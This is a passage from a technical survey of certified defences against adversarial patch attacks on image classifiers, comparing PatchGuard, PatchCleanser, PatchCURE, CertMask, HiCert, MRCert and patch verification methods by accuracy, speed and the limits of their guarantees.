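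| Classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean, 2% masks | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |

PatchCleanser therefore lowers clean accuracy by about one point and certifies more than twice as many images as BagNet-17 with robust masking (26.0%). Its advocates argue that a defence should not give up as much of the classifier's accuracy in advance as small receptive fields do. The argument for small receptive fields is speed. PatchGuard, which uses robust masking, processed 177 images per second, more than 80 times as many as PatchCleanser. On such hardware, PatchGuard could keep up with a camera that delivers 30 pictures a second, but PatchCleanser could not.

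Xiang and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between certified robustness, clean accuracy and computation. They attribute it to where in the network the defence intervenes, which is at the final features in PatchGuard and at the input in PatchCleanser.

### Splitting the network in two

PatchCURE places the masks between these extremes. It splits an $L$-layer network after layer $k$. The first $k$ layers have a small receptive field and run once per image. Double masking then covers parts of their feature map, and the remaining layers, which keep a large receptive field, classify each masked map.

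The proof applies PatchCleanser's argument to features. The formula for the corrupted window gives the largest block of features that a patch can change. The defence uses a set of masks in which at least one covers any such block, leaving only features identical to those of the clean image. If the later layers predict correctly for every pair of masks on the clean feature map, the image is certified.

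Only the layers before the masks need a small receptive field. Later layers can combine features from opposite ends of the image, because the right mask has already removed every corrupted feature. The network can therefore learn relations between distant parts, which a sum of local scores cannot express.

Setting $k = 0$ applies the masks to the input, which gives PatchCleanser. Setting $k = L$ restricts the receptive field of the whole backbone, so only average pooling and a linear classifier have to run for each mask. Repeating these two steps dozens of times adds little to the running time. During training, Xiang and colleagues put random masks on the feature map at layer $k$ so that the later layers learn to handle missing features.

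### Attention within fixed groups

For the early layers, Xiang and colleagues designed ViT-SRF, a vision transformer with a small receptive field. In an ordinary ViT-B, attention connects all tokens in the 14 by 14 grid in each of the 12 layers, so one corrupted token can affect the whole feature map after a single layer.

ViT-SRF divides the tokens into fixed groups that do not overlap and allows attention only within each group. Tokens keep the same group from layer to layer, so the receptive field does not grow with depth as it does with 3-by-3 convolutions. Xiang and colleagues tested three layouts:

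| Layout | Tokens per group | Receptive field | Groups a 32-pixel patch can touch | Share hidden by two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 pixels | 4 of 49 | up to 16% |
| Narrow columns | 14 × 1 | 224 × 16 pixels | 3 of 14 | up to 43% |
| Wide columns | 14 × 2 | 224 × 32 pixels | 2 of 7 | up to 57% |

The last two columns follow from the formula for the corrupted window. If the masks move one group at a time, the squares require 36 masks, the narrow columns 12 and the wide columns 6.

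Restricting attention also reduces the number of token pairs to compare. For nine tokens, full attention compares 36 pairs, while attention within three groups of three compares nine. The time this saves roughly offsets the extra work of rearranging the tokens. Without a defence, the version with wide columns processed 195 images per second, slightly more than ViT-B, and had a clean accuracy of 79.4%. The version with squares processed 167 images per second and had a clean accuracy of 72.7%.

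### What the split point controls

The table shows how PatchCURE performs on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the pixels. Xiang and colleagues measured all the speeds on one workstation graphics card.

| Defence | Restricted layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ViT-B | – | 83.7% | – | 191.7 |
| Wide columns | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
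| Wide columns | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| Wide columns | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| Wide columns | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| Wide columns | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| Narrow columns | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| Narrow columns | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| Squares | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

Moving the split towards the input makes the defence slower because more layers have to run under every mask. If all layers cost the same and the later ones run $N$ times, the total relative to one ordinary pass is

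$$\frac{k + (12-k)N}{12}$$

For the wide columns, the operation counts fit this formula with $N \approx 8$, which is consistent with six masks in the first round and further passes for images on which the masked predictions disagree. At $k = 6$, the formula gives 4.5 times the computation of a single pass, and Xiang and colleagues measured 4.3 times.

The first few unrestricted layers slow the model the most relative to the accuracy they add. Leaving one layer unrestricted cuts throughput by more than 40% and raises clean accuracy by 0.8 points and certified accuracy by 1.7. With six unrestricted layers, clean accuracy is within half a point of what the wide columns reach with all 12 unrestricted. Certified accuracy rises by only 3.6 points over the whole range, so moving the split point alone cannot bring this layout close to PatchCleanser.

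The rows with $k = 0$ suggest that mask shape is the reason. No layer has restricted attention at that setting, so the layout determines only the shape of the masks. Certified accuracy still varies from 47.8% with wide columns to 61.6% with squares, while clean accuracy varies by at most 0.3 points. A full-height mask hides much more of the image than a square one, and a certificate requires a correct prediction with two masks in place.

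A larger network can replace some of this repeated computation. ViT-L, which has 24 attention layers, reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy with wide columns in every layer, at 58.0 images per second. These results are about the same as those of ViT-B with nine restricted layers, but ViT-L used more than twice as much memory.

### Choosing the size of the receptive field

When every layer has a restricted field, the best width depends on whether clean or certified accuracy matters more. Among the transformers, the wide columns have the highest clean accuracy and the lowest certified accuracy. With the squares, two masks hide far less of the image, but the small receptive fields make clean accuracy 7 points lower than with the wide columns, and certified accuracy is no better than with the narrow columns.

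Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with BagNets:

| Network, double masking on final features | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 65.4% | 44.1% | 115.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 70.8% | 42.2% | 136.8 |
| BagNet-45 | 72.4% | 34.9% | 132.5 |

One appendix table swaps the certified figures for BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, but two other tables have them in the order given here. Increasing the receptive field from 17 to 33 pixels raises clean accuracy by more than 5 points and lowers certified accuracy by about 2. Increasing it further to 45 pixels raises clean accuracy by only 1.6 points and lowers certified accuracy by 7.3.

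Small receptive fields have a greater advantage when the patch is large. A patch wider than 65 pixels can touch four of the seven wide columns, so two masks can hide the whole feature map and leave nothing to classify. This happens with narrow columns only above 81 pixels, and with squares only above 161. Xiang and colleagues did find that wide columns lose certified accuracy fastest as the patch grows. They recommend the smallest receptive field that still gives acceptable clean accuracy.

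The share of images that can be certified also varies between datasets. With wide columns in the first six layers, PatchCURE certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 images but only 33.8% of SVHN house numbers, although clean accuracy was above 95% on both. The difference may arise because digits are narrow, so a full-height mask can easily cover one completely.

### The same features with a better rule

PatchCURE's fastest versions restrict every layer, as PatchGuard does, but certify many more images. Xiang and colleagues compared the two rules on the same networks:

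| Network | Robust masking: clean / certified | Double masking: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 60.4% / 27.6% | 65.4% / 44.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 67.2% / 24.0% | 70.8% / 42.2% |
| ViT-SRF, narrow columns | 75.2% / 29.9% | 76.3% / 47.1% |

Replacing robust masking with double masking raises certified accuracy by 16 to 18 points. The proof for robust masking removes two windows of evidence from the correct class but only one from a rival, while double masking removes the same two windows from every class. If no score is negative, every image that robust masking certifies at its default threshold also passes the double-masking test on the same scores, but not vice versa.

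Part of the accuracy loss usually blamed on small receptive fields came from older training methods. With a newer training recipe, undefended BagNet-17 reached 67.3% accuracy on ImageNet instead of 56.5%, and its gap to ResNet-50 shrank from 19.6 points to 12.8. The newer recipe raised the certified accuracy of robust masking by only 1.6 points.

### CertMask: one round of masks

*CertMask* goes back to an ordinary classifier with no limit on its receptive field and tries to avoid the second round of masking. It arranges the masks so that several of them, usually six, each fully cover any possible patch. If all predictions agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly six times, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

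*CertMask* reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy with ViT-B and 2% patches on ImageNet, compared with 83.9% and 62.1% for PatchCleanser in the same tests. These would be the best results by a wide margin, but the paper's theorems prove only that enough masks cover the patch, not that the voting rule then finds the correct label.

The rule can fail because the attacker influences all the other predictions. Suppose exactly six masks cover the patch and return the correct label. A seventh mask that leaves only a small part of the patch visible may also return the correct label. That label then appears seven times instead of six, and CertMask falls back on the majority label, which the attacker may control.

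The certified figures look more like those for detection, which requires correct predictions only under single masks. Xiang and colleagues report 74.3% for detection with a ViT that tries masks over the whole image. Repeating CertMask's set of masks six times added votes but did not change its accuracies, which stayed at 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified against 3% patches. Without a proof of the voting rule, 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's certified accuracy for recovering the label.

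The saving in computation is also uncertain. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, but CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch, its masks are 48 pixels wide, and its formula gives

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

passes per image. PatchCleanser averaged the equivalent of about 68 on clean images. *CertMask* gives no measured times that could settle the comparison.

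### HiCert: using low confidence as a warning

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a defence that addresses detection instead of recovery. It also uses masks with an ordinary classifier whose receptive field is unrestricted. HiCert differs from earlier detectors in how it treats images that the classifier gets wrong under some masks.

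One example is a 50 km/h sign that the classifier recognises when unmasked but mistakes for a 100 km/h sign under some masks. An attacker who places the patch beneath one of those masks may be able to make the classifier predict 100 km/h under every mask. A detector that checks only for disagreement between the predictions would then miss the attack. Earlier methods therefore cannot certify such an image.

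HiCert adds a confidence threshold $\tau$. It raises an alarm if any masked prediction has a different label from the unmasked one or a confidence below $\tau$. An image is certified if every wrong masked prediction has a confidence below $\tau$.

The proof again considers the mask that covers the patch. The attacker cannot change the prediction made with this mask. If that prediction is correct, it disagrees with the attacker's wrong label and causes an alarm. If it is wrong, its confidence is below $\tau$, so it causes an alarm whether or not it matches the attacker's label. PatchGuard++ uses its threshold in the opposite way, to ignore masked predictions with low confidence.

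On ImageNet with 2% patches, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, from 9.1 for ViP, the best earlier method. The certificate can also cover images that the classifier gets wrong without a patch, but HiCert then raises an alarm for the clean image too. A higher threshold certifies more images but causes more alarms, and at $\tau = 1$ the detector raises one for every image. The small gap therefore does not mean HiCert can recover more labels than PatchCleanser.

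### MRCert: certifying an image that already contains a patch

The certificates for PatchCleanser and PatchCURE start from a clean image, whereas a picture received in use may already contain a patch. Both defences can return the correct label for such a picture but cannot certify it. The certificate requires every masked prediction to match the prediction for the unmasked picture. The patch makes the unmasked prediction wrong, while the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so the two predictions differ.

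*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks at once. If no pair of masks changes the ordinary prediction, MRCert returns that prediction, and certifies it if no set of three masks changes it either. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose prediction stays the same when any two more are added. It returns that prediction, and certifies it if adding three more never changes it either.

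Such a certificate means no further patch could change the returned label. Replacing the attacker's patch with the original pixels counts as a further patch, so MRCert would return the same label for the clean image. Guaranteeing this in advance from a clean image requires its prediction to stay the same under every combination of four masks. One mask covers the attacker's patch, leaving three for the check on the patched image.

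MRCert still restricts receptive fields by running on PatchCURE's ViT-SRF with narrow columns in the first six layers. The column layout keeps the number of mask combinations manageable. Twelve masks give 793 selections of up to four, whereas 36 square masks would give 66,711. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

The table compares the two defences on clean ImageNet images. The last column gives the share of images for which MRCert guarantees a correct label and a certificate for every patched version.

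| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even when patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The stronger guarantee is harder to achieve for larger patches because the masks are wider. Against a 32-pixel patch, each mask hides three of the 14 columns, so four masks can leave only two visible, compared with at least six for a 16-pixel patch.

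Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with 16-pixel patches. When the patch changed the ordinary prediction, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate in 35.1% of cases, and PatchCURE in none. But PatchCURE recovered the correct label more often overall, for 67.6% of the attacked images compared with 62.4% for MRCert. The attack targeted the network without accounting for the masking procedure, so a stronger attack could lower these recovery rates.

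Using ViT-SRF with square groups might improve MRCert. Zhou and colleagues say that this model cannot handle two patches, but Xiang and colleagues used it to certify 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32-pixel patches. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE's protection against two patches requires the same condition as MRCert's guarantee for patched images. Square groups might therefore more than double the 15.6% in the table, though clean accuracy would be about 9 points lower.

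### The best results at each speed

PatchCleanser still certifies the most ImageNet images against one 2% patch among defences that recover the label and have a complete proof. *CertMask* reports that PatchCleanser reaches 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy with a later training method called MSGreedyCutout. It still needs dozens of passes per image with this training.

At close to the speed of an ordinary ViT-B, PatchCURE with narrow columns in all 12 layers is the strongest, with 47.1% certified and 76.3% clean accuracy. Wide columns suit users who would accept 3 points less certified accuracy for 2 points more clean accuracy. Both are more accurate on clean and attacked images than the smoothed transformer of Salman and colleagues, which certified 38.2% of images and processed less than one image per second in the same tests.

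Between these extremes the ranking is less clear. Xiang and colleagues' claim that PatchCURE gives the best accuracy at every speed holds only if PatchCleanser counts as one of its settings. PatchCleanser's faster version certified 55.1% of images at 12.5 images per second, while narrow columns with no restricted layers certified 53.8% at 8.3. Restricting the first six layers looks like a better compromise. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, that version kept 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy, and by the formula for computation it needs a little over half as much as the unrestricted version.

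## What the guarantee does not cover

A certificate applies only to the patches in its threat model. It does not cover larger patches, patches of a different shape, several patches at once, or small changes to the whole image. The formula for the corrupted window shows how much of the guarantee remains in each case.

### Larger patches

Xiang and colleagues report that robust masking with BagNet-17 on ImageNet achieves certified accuracies of 32.2%, 26.0% and 19.7% against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels. Accuracy on clean images falls by only one percentage point over the same range, so measuring it would not reveal how much protection is lost.

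On ImageNette, the defence still certified about half the images against 96-pixel patches. At 192 pixels, the window is $(192 + 17 - 1)/8 = 26$ positions wide, the full width of BagNet-17's output map. The mask then removes every output, and accuracy falls to 10%, the chance level for ImageNette's ten classes.

Vote counting reaches its limit sooner. The outputs that the patch cannot affect must outvote those it can, so the affected window must cover less than half of the map. For BagCert on CIFAR-10, this limits the patch to 16 pixels wide with a 7-pixel receptive field, and to 10 pixels wide with a 13-pixel field. The table shows the average lead that the unaffected outputs need against a 10-by-10 patch, which covers about 10% of the image. This lead cannot exceed 1.

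| Field | Reachable outputs, of 1,024 | Average lead required elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 196 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 324 | 0.46 |
| 11 | 400 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 484 | 0.90 |

This was the largest patch that Metzen and Yatsura tested, and they could still certify some images against it using a network with a 7-pixel field. To certify an image with a 13-pixel field, nearly every output outside the window would have to count towards the correct class and not towards its closest competitor.

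BagCert uses the patch size only to compute the certificate, not to make the prediction, so a defender can check the same prediction against several sizes. Robust masking needs a mask size in advance, and overestimating it lowers certified accuracy more on small images. On CIFAR-10, a mask designed for 8-by-8 patches certified 52.8% of images against 2-by-2 patches, compared with 63.8% for a mask of the right size. On ImageNette, a similarly oversized mask lowered certified accuracy by only about 3 points.

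### Long, thin patches

Most published results are for square patches, but an attacker need not use a square. In Metzen and Yatsura's tests with rectangles covering 24 pixels, BagCert with a 7-pixel receptive field certified at least 40% of the images against every shape, but column smoothing certified almost none against wide, flat patches.

The cause is the number of columns such a patch crosses. With columns 4 pixels wide, a patch of width $m$ touches $m + 3$ of the 32 columns, whatever its height. The table gives the lead that Levine and Feizi's condition requires for such a patch, ignoring ties, and the number of outputs the same patch reaches in BagCert.

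| Patch, width × height | Columns touched, of 32 | Lead required, in votes | BagCert outputs reached, of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 27 | more than 54 | 210 |
| 12 × 2 | 15 | more than 30 | 144 |
| 6 × 4 | 9 | more than 18 | 120 |
| 4 × 6 | 7 | more than 14 | 120 |
| 2 × 12 | 5 | more than 10 | 144 |
| 1 × 24 | 4 | more than 8 | 210 |

No class can lead by more than 32 votes, so column smoothing cannot certify any image against the 24-by-1 patch. Against the 12-by-2 patch, at least 31 of the 32 columns must vote for the correct class. Tall, thin patches are easier for column smoothing to defend against than square ones. Using rows instead of columns would not solve the problem, because tall patches would then be the harder ones and the attacker can turn the patch.

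BagCert's receptive fields are square, so they extend equally far horizontally and vertically. The thinnest strips can affect 75% more outputs than the 6-by-4 patch, but still only a fifth of the output map.

The fastest versions of PatchCURE share the weakness of column smoothing because they also divide the image into columns. Once a patch is more than 65 pixels wide, two masks can hide all seven of these wide columns. A strip 66 pixels wide and one pixel high therefore removes the guarantee, although it covers only 0.13% of a 224-by-224 image. An attack using this strip might still fail, but the proof no longer rules out its success. With square groups of tokens, the same strip touches only 4 of the 49 groups.

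Xiang and colleagues tested PatchGuard on nine rectangular patches of 2,112 to 2,304 pixels, about 4.5% of the image, fitting the mask to each. Certified accuracy on ImageNette ranged from 78.0% to 80.7%. They conclude that certified accuracy depends mainly on the number of pixels in the patch and much less on its shape.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 11.7% and 13.7% for the two longest strips (16 by 144 pixels, in either orientation) and 14.2% for a 48-pixel square. The window formula gives 80 reachable outputs for the strips and 64 for the square. The other six shapes reach between 63 and 66 outputs, with certified accuracy from 13.4% to 15.3%. The results therefore fit the number of reachable outputs slightly better than the number of pixels.

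These figures assume that the defender knows the shape in advance, which Xiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A single mask large enough for both orientations of the longest strip would have to cover 20 by 20 of the 26 by 26 outputs. Letting the rule choose among several mask shapes may work better. At the default threshold, the proof holds as long as the corrupted window is one of the candidates, because the mask then removes at least as much evidence as that window contains. However, the correct class would lose its strongest window of any permitted shape, which would lower certified accuracy by an amount that nobody appears to have measured.

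### Several patches

A certificate for one patch can fail against two, even if each is small. Xiang and colleagues discuss three ways to extend PatchGuard to multiple patches. The simplest is to treat a region containing all the patches as a single large patch. This works if they are close together, but two patches in opposite corners would require a region the size of the image.

Another way to defend against two patches is to mask individual outputs instead of a block. Two 32-pixel patches can corrupt at most 72 of BagNet-17's outputs. If the defence removes the 72 highest scores of each class, wherever they are, a wrong class again keeps no more evidence than it had in the clean image. But the correct class may lose 72 outputs to the patches and its 72 strongest remaining outputs to the mask. Even against a single patch, masking individual outputs removes more of the correct class's evidence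 than masking a block, because the strongest scores are usually spread over the object.

The third option is a rule that does not depend on where the corrupted outputs are, such as clipping or voting. For votes, the required lead simply doubles with the number of reachable outputs. The position-aware check also extends to several patches without trying every combination of positions. For a given rival, let $D$ be the total lead of the correct class and $D_W$ its lead inside a window $W$. One patch can reduce $D$ by at most $|W| + D_W$, so $q$ patches cannot succeed if

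$$D > q \,\max_W \big(|W| + D_W\big)$$

This holds even if the windows overlap, because the right-hand side then counts some of the damage twice.

PatchCURE handles several patches with more masks. To cover $q$ patches, Xiang and colleagues use every combination of $q$ masks, and an image earns a certificate if the prediction is correct under every combination of $2q$. They tested this with two 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, using square groups of tokens in all 12 layers:

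| Patches | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Two | 72.0% | 34.9% | 164.6 |

Certified accuracy falls by about a quarter. Four masks can hide 16 of the 49 groups, compared with 8 for two masks, so the classifier must often work with two thirds of the features. There are now 630 pairs of masks to try instead of 36 single masks, but the speed hardly changes because only average pooling and a linear layer run for each pair.

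A small receptive field loses its advantage as the number of patches grows. A pixel can lie in the receptive fields of up to nine BagNet-17 outputs, three in each direction, so 81 well-placed pixels in a 9 by 9 grid can reach all 676 outputs. A 32 by 32 patch changes 1,024 pixels but reaches only 36 outputs. The defence therefore depends more on the altered pixels being close together than on their number.

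### From pixels to real objects

The threat model limits the patch's size in pixels, which for a real sticker depends on its distance from the camera. A sticker that appears 32 pixels wide from 10 metres away appears 64 pixels wide from 5 metres and 128 from 2.5. At these distances it can affect 36, 100 and 324 outputs of BagNet-17, respectively. As a camera approaches a road sign, a sticker on the sign may therefore grow beyond the certified size. If the system first crops the sign and scales it to a fixed size, the limit applies instead to the share of the sign that the sticker covers.

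Patterned clothing is further from the guarantee's assumptions. A shirt can cover much of the person wearing it, has an irregular outline and changes shape as the person moves. Patterns on a shirt and a hat also form two separate regions. A certificate for one square covering 2% of the image does not apply to such clothing, and a mask large enough to cover the clothing might hide most of the person.

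The threat model also requires the rest of the image to stay the same, but a camera may change pixels outside the patch. JPEG compression processes brightness in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a patch can alter every pixel in each block it touches, and changes to colour can spread further. A 32-pixel patch can touch five blocks in each direction. It then acts like a 40-pixel patch and can reach 49 outputs in BagNet-17 instead of 36. The defender can allow for this by certifying a larger patch. A bright sticker that makes the camera darken the whole picture is harder to handle, because its effect is not confined to a small region.

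### Small changes over the whole image

The guarantee does not cover attacks that change every pixel slightly, because they can influence every local output, however small the receptive fields are. Proofs based on vote counts require some outputs that the attacker cannot influence, and proofs for masking defences require at least one mask that leaves only clean pixels visible.

An attack that changes the whole image needs only a small effect on each output. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points at every output of BagNet-17. If the outputs are simply averaged, a patch that reaches 36 of them has to reduce the lead by more than 37 points at each one to change the prediction. An attack on the whole image has to reduce it by only slightly more than 2 points at every output. Robust masking would remove 36 outputs from each class, but the attacker has also altered the other 640. Clipping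 limits extreme scores, but this attack does not need them.

How easily small changes can shift a score depends on the network's derivatives. If $g_j$ is the derivative of a score with respect to input value $j$, and each value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, then to a first approximation the score can change by

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$$

A 17-by-17 colour square contains 867 values, while a 224-by-224 image contains 150,528. A small receptive field therefore gives the attacker fewer terms to add up for each local score, but the architecture does not limit the size of each term. A network that must distinguish classes from a few pixels may learn larger derivatives, and so have larger terms, than one that can use the whole image. The receptive field alone does not determine whether the smaller number of terms outweighs any increase in their size.

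The published results for these defences cannot settle the question. Metzen and Yatsura, for example, tested BagCert only with patches. Comparing BagNet with ResNet-50 would not isolate the effect of kernel size either, because the networks also differ in clean accuracy, number of weights and feature-map resolution. A controlled test would vary kernel size while keeping the training method and, as far as possible, these other properties the same. It would also need to separate kernel size from receptive field, because a deep stack of 3-by-3 layers can have a larger receptive field than a shallow network with much larger kernels.

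### Between the proof and the best attack

Even within the threat model, the certified accuracy is lower than the accuracy under the best known attack. Better attacks and better proofs could both narrow this gap.

Metzen and Yatsura's attack on BagCert tried only one of the 7,056 possible combinations of patch position and wrong class for each image, so another combination may be more vulnerable. A 5-by-5 patch has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and each image has nine wrong classes.

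The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls every output whose receptive field overlaps the patch, even slightly, and can choose each output independently. In practice, the same patch has to corrupt them all. A 5-by-5 patch contains 75 colour values and, with a 7-pixel receptive field, reaches 121 outputs with ten class scores each. The pixel values that reverse one output may leave its neighbour correct.

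Tighter limits on each output separately would not capture this dependence. To capture it, a verifier has to model how one patch affects all the outputs together. Two methods published in 2026 move in this direction, but their published experiments include no network with small receptive fields.

### Verification with a group lasso

*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) treats the patch's position as an unknown in an optimisation problem. The pixels are divided into fixed groups, and the attacker may alter at most $k$ groups. The change $\delta_g$ to each chosen group $g$ must satisfy $\|\delta_g\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, and the change to every other group must be zero. For a given wrong class, the verifier looks for the allowed change that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's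 score. If even this change does not put the wrong class ahead, no allowed change can make the network predict that class for the image.

Solving this exactly requires a yes-or-no variable for every group and for every unit in the network, since a unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. The solving time grows quickly with the size of the network. Nakagawa and colleagues first replace the variables for the units with a matrix that represents the products of all pairs of values in the network. An exact solution requires this matrix to have rank 1, meaning that a single vector determines all its entries. They require only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that makes the problem easier to solve.

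The choice of groups still requires yes-or-no variables. The group lasso replaces them with a limit on the total change:

$$\sum_g \|\delta_g\|_2 \le k\varepsilon$$

Every permitted attack satisfies this limit, because it changes at most $k$ groups by at most $\varepsilon$ each. Some attacks that are not permitted also satisfy it, such as smaller changes to more groups, so the verifier may fail to prove that some safe images are safe, but any proof it finds is still valid.

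To measure the effect of this last step, Nakagawa and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to 5 by 5 pixels and used networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units. On the largest network, the version with yes-or-no variables for the groups took 116 seconds, while the group lasso took 0.08 seconds. On the network with 10 units per layer, the group lasso raised the best value the attacker could reach by only 0.34% on average. The comparison does not measure the error from dropping the rank condition, because both versions drop it.

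A second test used full 28-by-28 digit images and an attacker who could alter one group of four pixels. Each network was tested on 100 images. The smaller network had two hidden layers of 20 units, and the larger had three layers of 100. The table gives the share of images verified against one specified wrong class. Bounded-MILP and CROWN are existing verifiers.

| Network and training | $\varepsilon$ | Group lasso | Bounded-MILP | CROWN |
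|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary | 0.02 | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Smaller, adversarial | 0.10 | 91% | 70% | 47% |
| Larger, ordinary | 0.02 | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| Larger, adversarial | 0.30 | 69% | 0% | 4% |

The comparison with the two existing methods is not like-for-like, because they verify against changes to the whole image. They may fail on a network because it is vulnerable to such changes, even if no change to one group could fool it. On the larger network with ordinary training, the new method verified fewer images than they did, which suggests that its approximation becomes loose there.

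The attack in these tests is also much weaker than a real patch. Four pixels with values from 0 to 1 can change by a Euclidean length of up to 2, while the tests allowed at most 0.3. The groups do not overlap, so a misaligned 2-by-2 patch can touch four of them, which would require $k = 4$.

Nakagawa and colleagues call their method the first formal verification framework specialised for patch attacks. This claim depends on a narrow definition, since the interval method of Chiang and colleagues already bounded a network's output for every position of an arbitrary patch. Nakagawa and colleagues' contribution is to handle all the positions in one problem, which matters most when the attacker can choose several groups.

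### FocusBranch: a few pixels anywhere

In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who may change a few pixels anywhere in the image by any amount. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ ways to choose five pixels from a 28-by-28 image. FocusBranch proves that large groups of these choices are safe together instead of checking each one.

For each group, the method replaces the network with linear lower and upper bounds. Each pixel then contributes separately to the bound, so the worst attack on the bound changes the five pixels with the largest contributions. If the correct class still has the highest score, the whole group is safe.

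If the proof fails, FocusBranch splits the group. It can create a separate case for each possible pixel, assuming in each case that the pixel is one of those changed. If that pixel is in an unimportant part of the background, it uses up one of the five changes, so the bound becomes tighter. FocusBranch can also split a large set of pixels into smaller, overlapping sets, chosen so that every relevant combination lies within at least one of them. It tests a sample of cases to estimate which strategy will be fastest, and passes any case it can't split further to an exact solver.

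Deng and colleagues first ran an attack to remove the images that it could break, then tried to verify the rest. Their results therefore show how far verification can narrow the gap. The table gives three of the networks, each tested on 100 images:

| Network | Changed pixels | Candidates left after the attack | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 512 neurons, digits | 5 | 57 | 52 | 5 |
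| | 6 | 46 | 29 | 17 |
| Convolutional, 3,604 neurons, digits | 5 | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| | 6 | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| Convolutional, 4,504 neurons, clothing | 5 | 54 | 32 | 22 |
| | 6 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

For the convolutional network on digits, the upper and lower bounds are equal at five pixels, so its robustness on these images is known exactly. Across 11 networks at five pixels, the attack failed on 740 of 1,100 cases, leaving them as candidates for verification. FocusBranch verified 641 of them, compared with 375 for the best earlier method, which narrowed the gap between the bounds from 33 percentage points to 9. FocusBranch is faster partly because it processes many cases at once on a graphics processor, which the earlier method could not do.

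Deng and colleagues tested the largest network, which had 34,688 neurons, on ten images with three changed pixels. They verified eight of nine candidates, in 13 minutes each on average. On CIFAR-10, with the same number of images and changed pixels, they verified four of five.

A proof for any five pixels covers every 2-by-2 patch at every position, and also two patches totalling five pixels. This is a much stronger guarantee than a defence against a single patch of that size needs. A 5-by-5 patch has only 576 positions on a 28-by-28 image, so a verifier for single patches could check each position in turn. The hard part would be bounding the network's response when all 25 pixels can take any value.

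Small receptive fields would help with that part, because everything outside the corrupted window stays constant. In the BagCert network with a 7-pixel field, each full feature map on CIFAR-10 contains $32 \times 32 \times 768 = 786{,}432$ values. A 5-by-5 patch can change at most $11 \times 11 \times 768 = 92{,}928$ of these, and only 37,632 after the first layer. But even 37,632 is more than the total number of neurons in the largest network Deng and colleagues tested.

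A verifier could be useful even if it solved only part of the problem. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 118 votes outside a window of 121 outputs, so the image is not certified for that window. If the verifier can prove that the patch cannot change two outputs at the window's edge, and both favour the correct class over the rival, the lead rises to 120 and only 119 outputs remain in doubt. The correct class then wins for that window even if the attacker controls all 119.

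## Object detection and other tasks

An image classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so the outputs that a patch cannot reach can outvote those it corrupts. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Whether it finds an object depends largely on the outputs near that object, and correct outputs elsewhere help little. A detector can also fail in more ways than a classifier. It may miss an object, report one that is not there, or put the wrong label on a box.

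### Attacks from outside the object

YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts several boxes, the probability that each box contains an object, and a probability for every class. One pass through a deep network produces all the predictions, and each cell's receptive field covers the whole image. This context makes detection more accurate, since a road, for example, makes a car more likely. R-CNN, an older design, ran the network separately on each candidate region. This kept the surroundings from affecting its predictions, but it was slower and less accurate.

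Patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* that such a patch works by adding one dominant feature to the image, while an attack on a detector has to affect many candidate boxes at once. However, an attacker can optimise a patch for the detector directly, and this patch can work without touching the object.

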